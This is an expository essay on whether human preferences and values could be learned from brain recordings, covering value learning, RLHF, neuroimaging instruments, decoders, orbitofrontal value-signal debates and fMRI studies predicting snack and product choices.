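# Can human values be learned from neural data? Why inferring preferences from brain activity is hard

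## What would it mean to learn a person's values from their brain?

Learning human values from neural data means measuring a person's brain activity to try to find out what they want, like or care about, in addition to watching what they do and asking them. The idea comes from neuroeconomics, which studies how brains evaluate options and choose between them, and AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Some alignment researchers hope that brain measurements could supply information that choices and ratings leave out. Neuroscientists can already predict some small choices from brain scans a little better than chance. How much further the method could go depends heavily on what "values" means.

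In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while they chose between two packages of the same snack. A statistical model used patterns of activity in a frontal region and a visual one to predict the choice with up to 61.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose one participant picks the bright packet over the plain one. A researcher might want to know which packet she will pick next time, how much she enjoys the snack while eating it, or which packet she would say she prefers. She might well answer "neither, it's the same snack". On reflection, she might add that a wrapper is no reason to choose anything and that she would rather have had an apple. That reflection may come from things she has cared about for years, such as her health or not wasting money. The 61.2% figure is only about picks, so it would be the same whether or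 not she enjoyed the snack or approved of her own choice.

A *revealed preference* is a ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices, such as picking the bright packet over the plain one. A *stated preference* is a ranking or rating that the person reports, including answers about hypothetical choices. An *endorsed preference* is one that she would stand by after informed reflection. On reflection, she might rank the apple above both packets even if she has never picked it. Her *values* are what she cares about over time, such as honesty or family. Pleasure differs from all of these because it is a feeling at a particular time, and people sometimes enjoy things they would not choose again.

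Neuroeconomists work mostly with *subjective value*, the worth of an option to a person at a given moment. They usually estimate it from choices, bids or ratings. It can change within the hour, since a chocolate bar is worth less to someone who has just eaten two. Computer scientists use the *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes. Engineers train a software agent to seek high scores under this rule, or an observer assumes that an agent is already doing so.

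The word "value" causes some confusion here. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward) a value is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is a moral or ethical principle, and that papers do not always make the intended sense clear. Neuroscientists who report that a brain region encodes value normally mean a third sense, subjective value, such as what a snack is worth to someone right now. Predicting what someone will choose, decoding a mental state such as enjoyment, and knowing which of her wishes ought to be satisfied are also different tasks. The data from van der Laan's participants made their choices slightly predictable but did not show which of their wishes ought to be satisfied.

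### How AI systems learn from behaviour

*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective. In practice, researchers have mostly taken "what people want" to mean preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes this habit and traces it to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. For a single user, the view it criticizes is that an aligned system should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. The habit is widespread, and researchers mostly don't argue for it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

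One way to infer preferences is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of the situations a person was in and what she did in each, and searches for a reward function that would explain her actions. The algorithm also needs an assumption about the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, which may be rational or biased. If the algorithm assumes a perfectly rational planner, and a shopper took a bright packet only because it caught her eye, the inferred reward function will assign value to bright packets.

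Developers of language models have relied more on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers fit a reward model, which assigns any text a single score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert illustrates the difficulty of comparing answers with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. There is no correct choice between them, as there is when the question is the name of the president. Raters' preferences also shift as they work through a long series of examples, although training treats each judgement as independent. Finally, a single score has to represent everything a rater liked or disliked about an answer.

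### The case for looking at the brain

Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both learn from outputs such as purchases, clicks and ratings. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes going further by training large AI models on brain recordings. Let B(t) be a person's brain activity over time and A(t) the actions that others can observe. Donoso argues that because voluntary actions originate in the brain, A(t) is a projection of B(t), as a shadow is of a solid object. Brain recordings give B\*(t), an approximation of B(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B\*(t) contains some of the information in B(t) that is missing from A(t), and that AI systems could learn from it.

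The argument depends almost entirely on B\*(t). It is almost trivially true that a whole brain contains more information than its owner's behaviour shows. We need separate evidence for the empirical claim that today's recordings also contain more, and that the extra information relates to what the person values rather than to the colour of the packet in front of her.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to safer AI, suggests that such a surplus might be useful for judgements people find hard to label, including moral ones, and for skills they cannot explain, such as avoiding an accident while driving. It also lists states that matter because they may not match behaviour, including intent, malice and sycophancy. A rater who praises an answer to please the experimenter gives the same score as one who means it. Mineault,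 Zanichelli and colleagues also worry that a system trained to copy outward behaviour can learn a shortcut that works in familiar cases and fails badly in unfamiliar ones. They hope that data on how a person reaches a decision would make such shortcuts less likely.

A more practical reason is that there are sometimes no choices to observe. For example, people don't buy clean air in shops. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) investigated whether people's brain responses to a set of prospects, recorded when they had no decision to make, could predict what they would choose if given the chance.

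An older proposal uses general knowledge about brains and needs no scan of the individual. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) argues for giving AI systems a rough prior picture of how human values arise, which they would then refine by observing and interacting with people. In one version of this picture, human cognition and several millennia of social and cultural evolution build on a base of mammalian values. The rest of the case for learning values from brains depends on measuring particular people, and therefore on what the instruments can detect.

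### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly. Neural activity changes the local supply of oxygenated blood, and the scanner can track this change because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. The resulting measurement is called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. fMRI is good at locating activity, both in deep structures and at the brain's surface. *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of methods in consumer research, gives a typical resolution of 2 to 3 millimetres. fMRI is weaker on timing, because the BOLD response peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neural activity begins, according to Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026) in *Brain-computer interface*. Many people can choose a snack in less time than that. Faster scanners give only limited help because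 the delay is in the blood flow.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks electrical activity directly, with millisecond timing, and the equipment is cheap and portable. Jain and colleagues describe one signal that is easy to detect even in a single trial, the *error-related potential*, which appears within half a second of a mistake. But EEG locates activity only to within a few centimetres, because a response measurable at the scalp sums over millions of synapses, the current passes through tissue, fluid and bone on its way out, and many different arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same voltages outside it (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*).

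Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head and measures how much the blood absorbs. Like fMRI, it tracks blood oxygen, but the device is wearable. It takes 2 to 10 readings a second, though the blood response it measures is still slow. Reviewers differ on how well it locates activity. *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* rates it far above EEG, while Jain and colleagues grade both as low. Depth is a more serious limit, since Phillips and colleagues report poor sensitivity beyond 1.5 to 2 centimetres beneath the skull. The two regions whose activity most often correlates with subjective value are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the ventral striatum, which is too deep inside the brain for a wearable light source to reach.

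Implanted electrodes avoid most of these compromises. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of these electrodes at roughly 100 times that of scalp EEG. Each electrode on the brain's surface, or on a probe running deep into it, picks up activity from about 500,000 surrounding neurons, and the finest microelectrodes can isolate a single neuron. But implanting electrodes requires surgery, so almost all human recordings of this kind come from patients, such as people with drug-resistant epilepsy, and doctors place the electrodes where treatment requires.

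Mineault and colleagues surveyed how fast brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain activity into text or commands, have transmitted information. They compare these rates with one estimate that a wide range of overt behaviour conveys at most 10 bits per second, and another that speech conveys 39. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) The implants in their survey reached about 7 to 13 bits per second, fMRI 3 to 7, free spelling by EEG usually just over 1, and fNIRS less than 0.1. An EEG system that had users look at flickering symbols reached nearly 17, but they consider that set-up less relevant to training AI.

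So a person would convey more information by talking than through a brain recording. The rates also come from tasks like spelling and recognising images, and nobody knows what they would be for values. Mineault and colleagues accept that before anyone collects brain data on a large scale, someone has to find a case where it provides information that behaviour cannot, or provides it at a lower cost per bit.

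### From a recording to a decoder

A *decoder* is a statistical model that predicts a choice, a rating or a mental state from brain activity. Researchers build nearly all decoders by the same routine, which *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains plainly.

First, a participant looks at snacks over a series of trials while a scanner measures the BOLD signal in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. The researchers then choose which voxels to analyze, such as those in the vmPFC. If they choose N voxels, each trial becomes a list of N numbers, or equivalently a point in N-dimensional space.

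Each point then needs a label. The experiment used as the worked example in *Leave-One-Trial-Out, LOTO, a general approach to link single-trial parameters of cognitive models* collected its labels carefully. The participants, 30 of whom went into the scanner, had not eaten for three hours. Before scanning, they bid money for each of 48 snacks from German supermarkets in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, and at the end one randomly selected bid counted for real. In this kind of auction, the participant names the most she would pay, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price; otherwise she keeps her money. If a snack is worth €2 to her, bidding €3 risks buying it at €2.80, and bidding €1 risks missing it at €1.50. Her best strategy is to bid what the snack is worth to her, which is why *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in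 the Human Brain* presents these bids as a measure of subjective value.

Fitting comes next. The simplest decoders are linear. They multiply the activity x in each voxel by a weight w and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b

For a choice between two packets, a positive score means "bright" and a negative score means "plain". Fitting the model means finding the weights and the constant b that best separate the two kinds of trial. For bids, the score can be used directly as the predicted amount.

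With hundreds of voxels and only a few dozen trials, some set of weights will match the labels by luck. Researchers therefore fit the decoder on part of the data and test it on the rest, repeat this until each part has been the test set, and average the results. If the average beats chance by more than luck would explain, the activity contains information that separates the conditions. Ritchie and colleagues argue that decoding alone cannot show whether the brain uses that information.

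The difficulty of the test also depends on which data the researchers leave out when they train the model. Predicting new trials with the same person and the same snacks is easiest. New snacks are harder, and new people harder still, because patterns of brain activity differ markedly between individuals. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* reports predictions for both new items and new groups of people, and describes them as accurate enough to establish that the approach is feasible.

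The labels are the weak point of this approach. The aim was to get past choices and ratings, but decoders are usually trained to predict those same choices and ratings. A decoder fitted to choices predicts revealed preferences, one fitted to questionnaire answers predicts stated preferences, and one fitted to bids predicts subjective value at the time of bidding, which can depend on how hungry the participant is. Even Smith and colleagues, who recorded brain responses while participants were not making choices, needed actual choices to fit their models. Random errors in the labels tend to average out over many trials, but systematic errors don't. If participants favour whichever packet is on the left, a good decoder will reproduce that bias, and its measured accuracy will rise as a result. Labels for endorsed preferences are scarcer still, because participants would first have to complete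 a process of informed reflection and report their conclusions, a step that snack experiments don't include. Accuracy scores also can't settle which label should count as the true preference.

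## Does the brain carry a signal of how much things are worth to a person?

A decoder can predict a bid without finding anything in the brain that corresponds to worth. If the snacks a person likes also look different from the ones she dislikes, activity in visual areas may be enough to predict her bids. Many neuroeconomists make the stronger claim that the brain computes a subjective value for each option and that people choose by comparing these values. If they are right, choices and bids are imperfect readings of a quantity that a better instrument might measure directly. Neuroscientists have found plenty of activity in monkeys and people that rises and falls with subjective value, but they disagree about whether it is a value signal or merely accompanies choosing.

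### Monkeys choosing between juices

Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The amounts had to vary because a choice between equal amounts of grape and apple juice shows only which one the monkey prefers. Researchers can measure how much more it values grape juice by adding apple juice until it picks each offer equally often. In an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), grape juice is worth three times as much as apple. With this exchange rate, researchers can express the value of every offer in a single unit and check whether a neuron's firing follows that value or something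 simpler, such as the flavour.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of cell found in the experiment. The firing of offer value cells varied with the value of one of the juices. The firing of chosen value cells varied with the value of whichever juice the monkey took, so at the Gazette's exchange rate such a cell would fire equally for six units of apple and two of grape. Taste cells signalled only which juice the monkey had chosen. These variables explained the recordings better than the many others that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tried, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. The cells' firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so the cells were not simply preparing a movement.

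In a follow-up study, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) varied the alternative offered alongside a given juice. Cells that tracked the value of apple juice responded the same way whether the other offer was grape juice or water. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this menu invariance and connect it to transitivity, a basic requirement of rational choice, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If each good has the same value regardless of the alternative, choices based on those values must be transitive.

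Other laboratories found that OFC neurons also respond to how likely a reward is, how long it takes to arrive and how much effort it requires. In one experiment that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. The firing of OFC neurons followed the rate at which the macaques traded juice for pictures, which is hard to explain as a response to taste.

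### One scale for snacks, money and trinkets

In people, most of the evidence comes from fMRI and concerns the vmPFC, which includes the inner part of the OFC. Rangel and Clithero, in *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, describe an early experiment by Plassmann and colleagues (2007). Hungry volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of familiar snacks and bid for the right to eat them afterwards, in an auction where their best strategy was to bid what each snack was worth to them. Activity in the vmPFC, and in an area on the upper right side of the frontal lobes, rose with the bid. On some trials the experimenters dictated the bid, so the volunteers saw the food but did not need to value it. Comparing the two kinds of trial helped rule out that the activity was just an emotional reaction to seeing the food.

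Similar correlations appeared when people chose between money now and money in several months, and when they accepted or refused coin-flip gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. Lebreton and colleagues (2009) found value-related activity in the vmPFC even when people looked at things without having to choose between them. Such a signal could help with things like clean air, where there are no choices to observe.

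Some neuroeconomists, including Levy and Glimcher, interpret such results as evidence for a common currency. On this view, to compare a meal with a sum of money, the brain would first convert both into a single measure of worth and then compare the amounts. Other neuroeconomists have extended the idea to delays and effort, which would lower an option's worth on the same scale. Rangel and Clithero cite an experiment by Chib and colleagues (2009) in which people chose among foods, monetary gambles, and souvenirs from the Caltech bookstore. The same area of the vmPFC tracked the value of all three, whichever kind of good served as the fixed alternative.

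Two meta-analyses of published imaging studies, by Bartra and colleagues (2013) and by Clithero and Rangel (2014), found that the correlation between vmPFC activity and subjective value recurs across studies, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of a few small experiments. But pooling can't show what the activity represents, because a confound shared by most of the studies would also appear in the pooled result. Finding activity for different goods in the same location also doesn't prove that their values are represented on the same scale. One voxel contains a great many neurons, and some of them might respond to food while others respond to money. A common currency would also require that two different goods produce equal activity when a person values them equally.

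It is also unclear whether the human and monkey findings concern the same signal. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai consider the overall agreement impressive, but they point out that imaging studies often locate value-related activity nearer the midline than single-cell recordings do, and that the two areas have few connections with each other. They say the cause of this mismatch is unclear. It may come from differences between the species, the long training that monkeys receive, or the scanner, which often picks up a weak or distorted signal from the central OFC.

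### Does equal preference mean equal activity?

Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, came closer to testing whether different goods share a scale. They used economists' indifference curves, each of which joins all the bundles of goods that a person likes equally. If she likes 8 ml of a sugary milkshake exactly as much as 3 ml of it with 4 ml of a fatty one, both bundles lie on the same curve. Bundles she likes more lie on a higher curve. A signal of overall worth should therefore stay level along each curve and change from one curve to the next.

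Before the scan, each of 24 participants made 504 choices between bundles of the two milkshakes, and a pump delivered the chosen drinks after about one choice in five. Seak and colleagues used these choices to estimate three indifference curves per person, with five bundles on each. In the scanner, participants saw the 15 bundles one at a time, 24 times each. Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the OFC rose from lower curves to higher ones and showed no significant differences along a curve. The striatum and the OFC responded more to the preferred bundle in a pair even when it contained less of one milkshake, so they were not simply tracking the amount of fat or sugar.

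This is good evidence that some brain activity combines two components in roughly the proportions a person's choices imply, but it has limits. With 24 people, the lack of a significant difference along a curve does not show that the responses were equal. Seak and colleagues tested the regions they cared about most by looking for effects within small areas chosen in advance, which is reasonable but fairly lenient. Two milkshakes are also a modest test of a common currency, as they acknowledge when they suggest comparing food with money.

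On half the trials, participants went on to bid for the bundle out of 20 pence. Their bids agreed well with their earlier choices, rising from curve to curve and showing no trend along each one. But the amount of the bid correlated with activity in the vmPFC and the dorsal (upper) striatum, whereas activity in the OFC and the ventral striatum had followed the curves while participants were looking at the bundles. This difference does not show that people have two values for a milkshake, because looking at a bundle and moving a cursor to set a price are different activities, and a correlation that reaches significance in one region but not in another is weak evidence that the regions really differ. Still, anyone who wants to read values from a scan has to decide where to look, and the right region may depend on the task.

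In monkeys, the neural signal also changes when their preferences change. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* summarizes an experiment in which monkeys kept drinking mixtures of blackcurrant and grape juice. Grape juice gradually lost value relative to blackcurrant, and the monkeys' indifference curves flattened. The responses of OFC neurons shifted to match, as we would expect if they encode subjective value.

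### Damaging and stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

None of these correlations shows that the activity causes choices. One way to test this is to study animals with brain lesions. In a standard experiment, researchers let a monkey eat its fill of one food and then offer it a choice between that food and another. Healthy monkeys choose the other food, but monkeys with damage to the central OFC do so much less. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the amygdala also affected such choices, but that damage to several other areas, including the medial OFC, did not. This makes it harder to equate the monkey results with the human ones, because human value signals often appear close to the midline.

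Camille and colleagues studied people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). When choosing between combinations of foods, these patients violated transitivity significantly more often than healthy volunteers. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude from this study that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values, rather than just shifting a person's tastes.

They also report in their review that monkeys with central OFC damage keep their basic food preferences, which is a reason for caution. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) similarly argue in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that animals do not need the OFC for simple value-based behaviour when they have experienced the values directly. They ask whether the OFC's main job might instead be to make predictions. On that view, the monkey that has eaten its fill fails because it can't predict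 what the food will now be like, and its other preferences survive because they don't depend on that prediction.

Electrical stimulation is a more precise test, which Padoa-Schioppa's group used in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020). The researchers changed the activity of OFC neurons while monkeys chose between juices, and the monkeys' choices changed as a result, according to Washington University School of Medicine, where the group works. In a follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak stimulation disrupted the comparison of the two offers without altering the value of either.

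These experiments make it hard to dismiss OFC activity in monkeys as a by-product of choosing, but they are less decisive about what the activity represents. If some neurons represented apple juice but not its worth, stimulating them could also change what a monkey picks. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* concludes from recordings and light-controlled interference with neurons in rats that these signals do not drive choices directly, but instead help a learning process elsewhere in the brain update its expectations. The rodent OFC may not correspond closely to the primate one, so this does not refute the monkey results, but it does show that a genuine value signal need not drive choices directly.

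### Can animals choose without values?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reject the assumption behind most of this research. They define value strictly, as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that applies to every kind of good and has meaning without reference to the alternatives. They accept that the brain can work out something like this when it has to, but doubt that it normally does.

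People can choose between an orange and a car without pricing either, by taking the orange if they are very thirsty or the car if they need to get somewhere. When options are more alike, people can use shortcuts. Someone looking for a flat might pick the cheapest, or compare the flats on rent, size and location in turn and take the one that wins most often. Laboratory studies suggest that people prefer to look up information this way, comparing all the options on one attribute at a time rather than finishing with one option before starting the next. Vlaev and colleagues (2011) raised the possibility that the brain only compares options and never assigns a value to each one separately. Economists often treat value as a convenient description of how people choose, just as Milton Friedman described an expert billiards player as making shots as if he had mastered geometry.

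Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. They illustrate it with a type of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. The "critic" estimates how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole. The "actor" holds a tendency towards each action, which increases when the result is better than the critic's estimate and decreases when it is worse. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the four tendencies may be 0, 0, 1 and 0 after enough practice. This behaviour is optimal, since no action yields more than 3 drops. But an observer who took the tendencies for values would conclude that the fourth action was worthless, though it yields as much as the third.

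An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people sometimes learn how good an option is relative to its alternatives, rather than what it is worth on its own. Participants learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and separately which of two others gave punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right answer in its own pair. A person who had learned what each option was worth would have chosen the rewarding one.

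The alternative still involves value, because the critic requires some measure of how good an outcome was. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning models in this sense presuppose a common currency for rewards. But they argue that such a system need not store a consistent value for each thing a person might choose.

Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) can also be interpreted without a value signal. Some OFC neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship with it. When an experiment has only three or four options, neurons that identify the options could produce this pattern by chance. When a monkey sees two offers one after the other, the response to the second tends to follow the difference in value between them. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues,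 2019) reports the same result in many OFC neurons. That difference is the result of comparing the offers, whereas a value signal is supposed to be an input to the comparison.

Evidence in Rangel and Clithero's review partly counters Hayden and Niv's argument. In two human studies, the vmPFC response at the moment of choice depended on which items people were evaluating but not on which one they went on to choose, as expected of an input to the decision. However, those studies measured the vmPFC in people, while Hayden and Niv's examples come largely from single neurons in monkeys, so both accounts could be right.

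Hayden and Niv's most troubling objection is that nobody has an independent standard for value. Suppose researchers found neurons whose firing matched a monkey's preferences perfectly. Those neurons could encode either value or preference. To tell which, the researchers would need a case where the two differ, and they would need to know the value in that case without relying on the monkey's preferences. Anyone who hoped to use a brain signal to correct a person's mistaken choices would face the same difficulty, because they would need a reason to trust the signal over the choice when the two conflict.

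### A signal without a fixed scale

Even a true value signal might be hard to read, because neurons often respond to an option relative to its surroundings. One way they could do so is *divisive normalization*, a computation familiar from research on vision, in which the brain divides the response to each item by a total that includes the other items. For options in a choice, a simple version is

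firing rate = 100 × v / (5 + V)

where v is the value of one option and V is the sum of the values of everything on offer, including that option. The numbers 100 and 5 are constants picked here for easy arithmetic. Suppose a researcher records the response to an apple in three different choices:

| Value of the apple | Value of the alternative | Response to the apple |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 40 |
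| 4 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 |

The apple's value is the same in the first two rows, but the response halves because the alternative is better. In the last two rows the response is the same, although the apple is worth twice as much in one as in the other. Within any one choice, the better option gets the larger response, so the brain can choose correctly. But we can't determine what the apple is worth from a reading of 20 alone.

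A researcher who knew the two constants and recorded the response to each option separately could calculate the values. In the second row, the alternative produces a response of 55, and only values of 4 and 11 fit both responses. This is difficult with fMRI because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. If the constant 5 were zero, the responses would depend only on the ratio between the two values, so the researcher could not recover the values themselves, even in principle.

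The evidence is mixed on whether value signals are menu invariant, meaning that a neuron's response to one option doesn't depend on the alternative. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999), in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) responded weakly to a reward when the monkey's other option was better and strongly to the same reward when the other option was worse. They consider this the more common finding and take it to mean that the neurons express relative preference. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that a slower process, range adaptation, explains what Tremblay and Schultz saw. In range adaptation, neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of recently available values, and full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. A neuron's response could therefore be independent of the alternative on a given trial and still rescale over a run of good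 or bad offers.

Range adaptation also changes the value that a given firing rate represents. If a cell fires between 0 and 20 times a second, a rate of 10 might represent a value of 1 when offers go up to 2, and a value of 5 when they go up to 10. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range changes, so something in the decision circuit must correct for it. An outside observer would have to make the same correction. This is feasible in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the range, but it would be much harder when studying someone going about an ordinary day, whose recent options nobody has recorded.

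Hayden and Niv propose a test that does not depend on matching neurons to preferences. Researchers would teach an animal to associate each of two pictures with 0.1 ml of juice, then show it the two together for the first time. If neurons encode value on a common scale, their response should resemble the response to a different picture associated with 0.2 ml. The identity of the pictures or a planned movement could not easily explain a match. When Hayden and Niv wrote, they knew of nobody who had done the experiment. Seak and colleagues' milkshake experiment is a step towards it because it shows that activity can reflect two components at once. But a response that rises with preference across three curves might not have the fixed units needed to add values together.

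## How well does brain activity predict what people choose?

Brain activity can be useful for predicting choices even if researchers don't know whether it reflects value, attention or something else. With fMRI, researchers have typically predicted individual choices between two options correctly 55 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking people what they like has usually predicted their choices better. Brain activity has looked more promising for forecasting what large groups will do, and for checking whether people are telling the truth about what something is worth to them.

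### Shopping in a scanner

In *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) had people (26, according to Scientific American) shop while lying in a scanner. On each trial, participants saw a product, then its price, and then decided whether to buy it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose when participants liked a product. When the price was too high, activity rose in the insula and fell in the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), which contains the vmPFC. Each of these signals helped predict purchases even after the researchers accounted for participants' own reports. *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending*, which describes a later experiment with a version of the same task, summarizes the timing. Activity in the striatum predicted a purchase while the product and price were on the screen but no longer did so at the moment of decision,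 whereas activity in the vmPFC predicted it from when the price appeared onwards.

Participants bought only about 30% of the products, according to Knutson and colleagues' supplement, so someone who guessed "won't buy" every time would have been right about 70% of the time. An accuracy figure means little without this baseline, so researchers often use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" trials, which lowers the baseline to 50%.

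The participants in that experiment were already deciding what to buy when the scanner recorded them. But nobody buys clean air and some other goods, so researchers need to predict choices about them from brain activity recorded when people are not choosing. Tusche and colleagues (2010) tried something close to this. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Random Utility* that Tusche's team predicted choices with more than 75% accuracy, but Smith and colleagues point out that the choices were hypothetical, and people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones.

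Levy and colleagues (2011) scanned 12 people while they looked at 20 goods, including CDs, books, posters and five lottery tickets, about a dozen times each. Outside the scanner, participants then made real choices between every possible pair of goods, twice per pair. The researchers ranked the goods for each participant by how much activity each had produced in the medial prefrontal cortex, and predicted that the participant would choose the higher-ranked good in each pair. These predictions were right 56% of the time. Predictions based on the striatum were about as accurate (55%), and those based on a visual area at the back of the brain were no better than guessing.

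Accuracy was higher for goods that were further apart in the ranking, and reached 83% for the pair at the two extremes. But each of the 12 participants had only one such pair and chose between the two goods twice, so 83% means about 20 correct predictions out of 24. On a few trials in the scanner, participants also had to choose between the good on the screen and a sum of money. The analysis excluded those trials, but Smith and colleagues are concerned that participants may have been thinking about what they would buy during the other trials too.

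### A hundred snacks

Smith and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping the later choices secret. They scanned 35 people who had not eaten for four hours, and discarded the data from eight who moved their heads too much. Participants looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. To keep them interested, the researchers told them they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the snacks. Participants learned only after the scan that they would be choosing between snacks in pairs.

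The first ten participants saw the same snacks in several pairs, so a decoder could predict their choices by identifying a snack without measuring how much they wanted it. For example, if a participant chose crisps over two other snacks in the data used to fit the decoder, it could learn to recognize her brain's response to crisps and predict that she would choose them again. Smith and colleagues therefore predicted individual choices only for the other 17 participants, who saw each snack in just one pair. For each of them, the researchers fitted a decoder to 48 of the 50 pairs at a time and tested it on the other two.

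The method worked for just over half of these 17 people, predicting 68.2% of their choices correctly. For the others, accuracy was below 60% and statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Webb and colleagues give the overall rate, which includes both groups, as 61%. Still, the successes are unlikely to be luck. Guessing 50 choices would usually give a score within about 7 percentage points of 50%, and for most of the successful decoders, the chance of guessing that well was less than 1 in 100. Their predicted probabilities were also informative. When the predicted probability that a participant would choose a snack rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency of that choice rose by about 8.

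The decoders used activity from the whole brain, and accuracy fell when the researchers restricted them to the vmPFC and ventral striatum. Smith and colleagues suggest this happened because the scanner's signal is relatively poor in those regions, and because people pay more attention to things they want and get more excited about them, which affects activity elsewhere. So an accurate decoder can get much of its information from activity that isn't a value signal.

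### Why noise makes a real effect look small

A score of 56% could mean that brain activity has little to do with choice, or that it has a lot to do with choice but is hard to measure. Webb and colleagues tried to distinguish between these possibilities by reanalyzing the data on the 20 goods.

Their starting point is a standard result in statistics. Let x be the brain's true response to a good, and suppose that how much a person wants the good, y, depends on it:

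y = βx + e

Here β is the strength of the relationship and e covers everything else that affects y. The researcher can't see x. The scanner provides a measurement, m = x + u, where u is an error unrelated to x or e. If the researcher fits a straight line to y and m, its slope will approach the covariance of y and m divided by the variance of m:

slope = β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

The error u is unrelated to y, so it doesn't appear in the numerator, but it adds to the variance of the measurements, so it does appear in the denominator. The slope is therefore always closer to zero than β. If the error has three times the variance of the true response, the measured effect will be a quarter of its real size. The goods with the highest readings have them partly because their errors happened to be large and positive, so the true responses to those goods, and the participant's desire for them,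 are less exceptional than the readings.

This bias does not arise when researchers reverse the question and test whether brain activity rises with the amount people bid for a snack. Activity is then the outcome, so errors in measuring it add scatter around the fitted line without systematically flattening the line. Neuroscientists can therefore find a reliable value signal by averaging over enough trials and people, but still have great difficulty using it to predict what one person will choose.

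For choices between two options, Webb and colleagues use this model:

probability of choosing A = Φ(d / σ)

where d is the average difference in subjective value between A and B, σ is the amount of *choice noise*, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the goods are worth the same, the probability is 50%. If A is better by an amount equal to σ, the probability is 84%. Choice noise includes moment-to-moment changes in what each good is worth to the person, as well as slips in comparing them. The effect of measurement error in this kind of model is similar to its effect on a straight line, but larger.

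Participants chose between each pair of goods twice, which let the researchers distinguish choice noise from measurement error. The noise is different each time, but the brain measurements for the two goods, and any errors in them, are the same. Participants reversed their choice for only 9.3% of pairs, so their preferences were fairly firm. If choice noise alone explained why the scans predicted choices only slightly better than a coin flip, participants would have reversed their choice almost half the time. The brain measurements therefore missed most of the participants' preferences.

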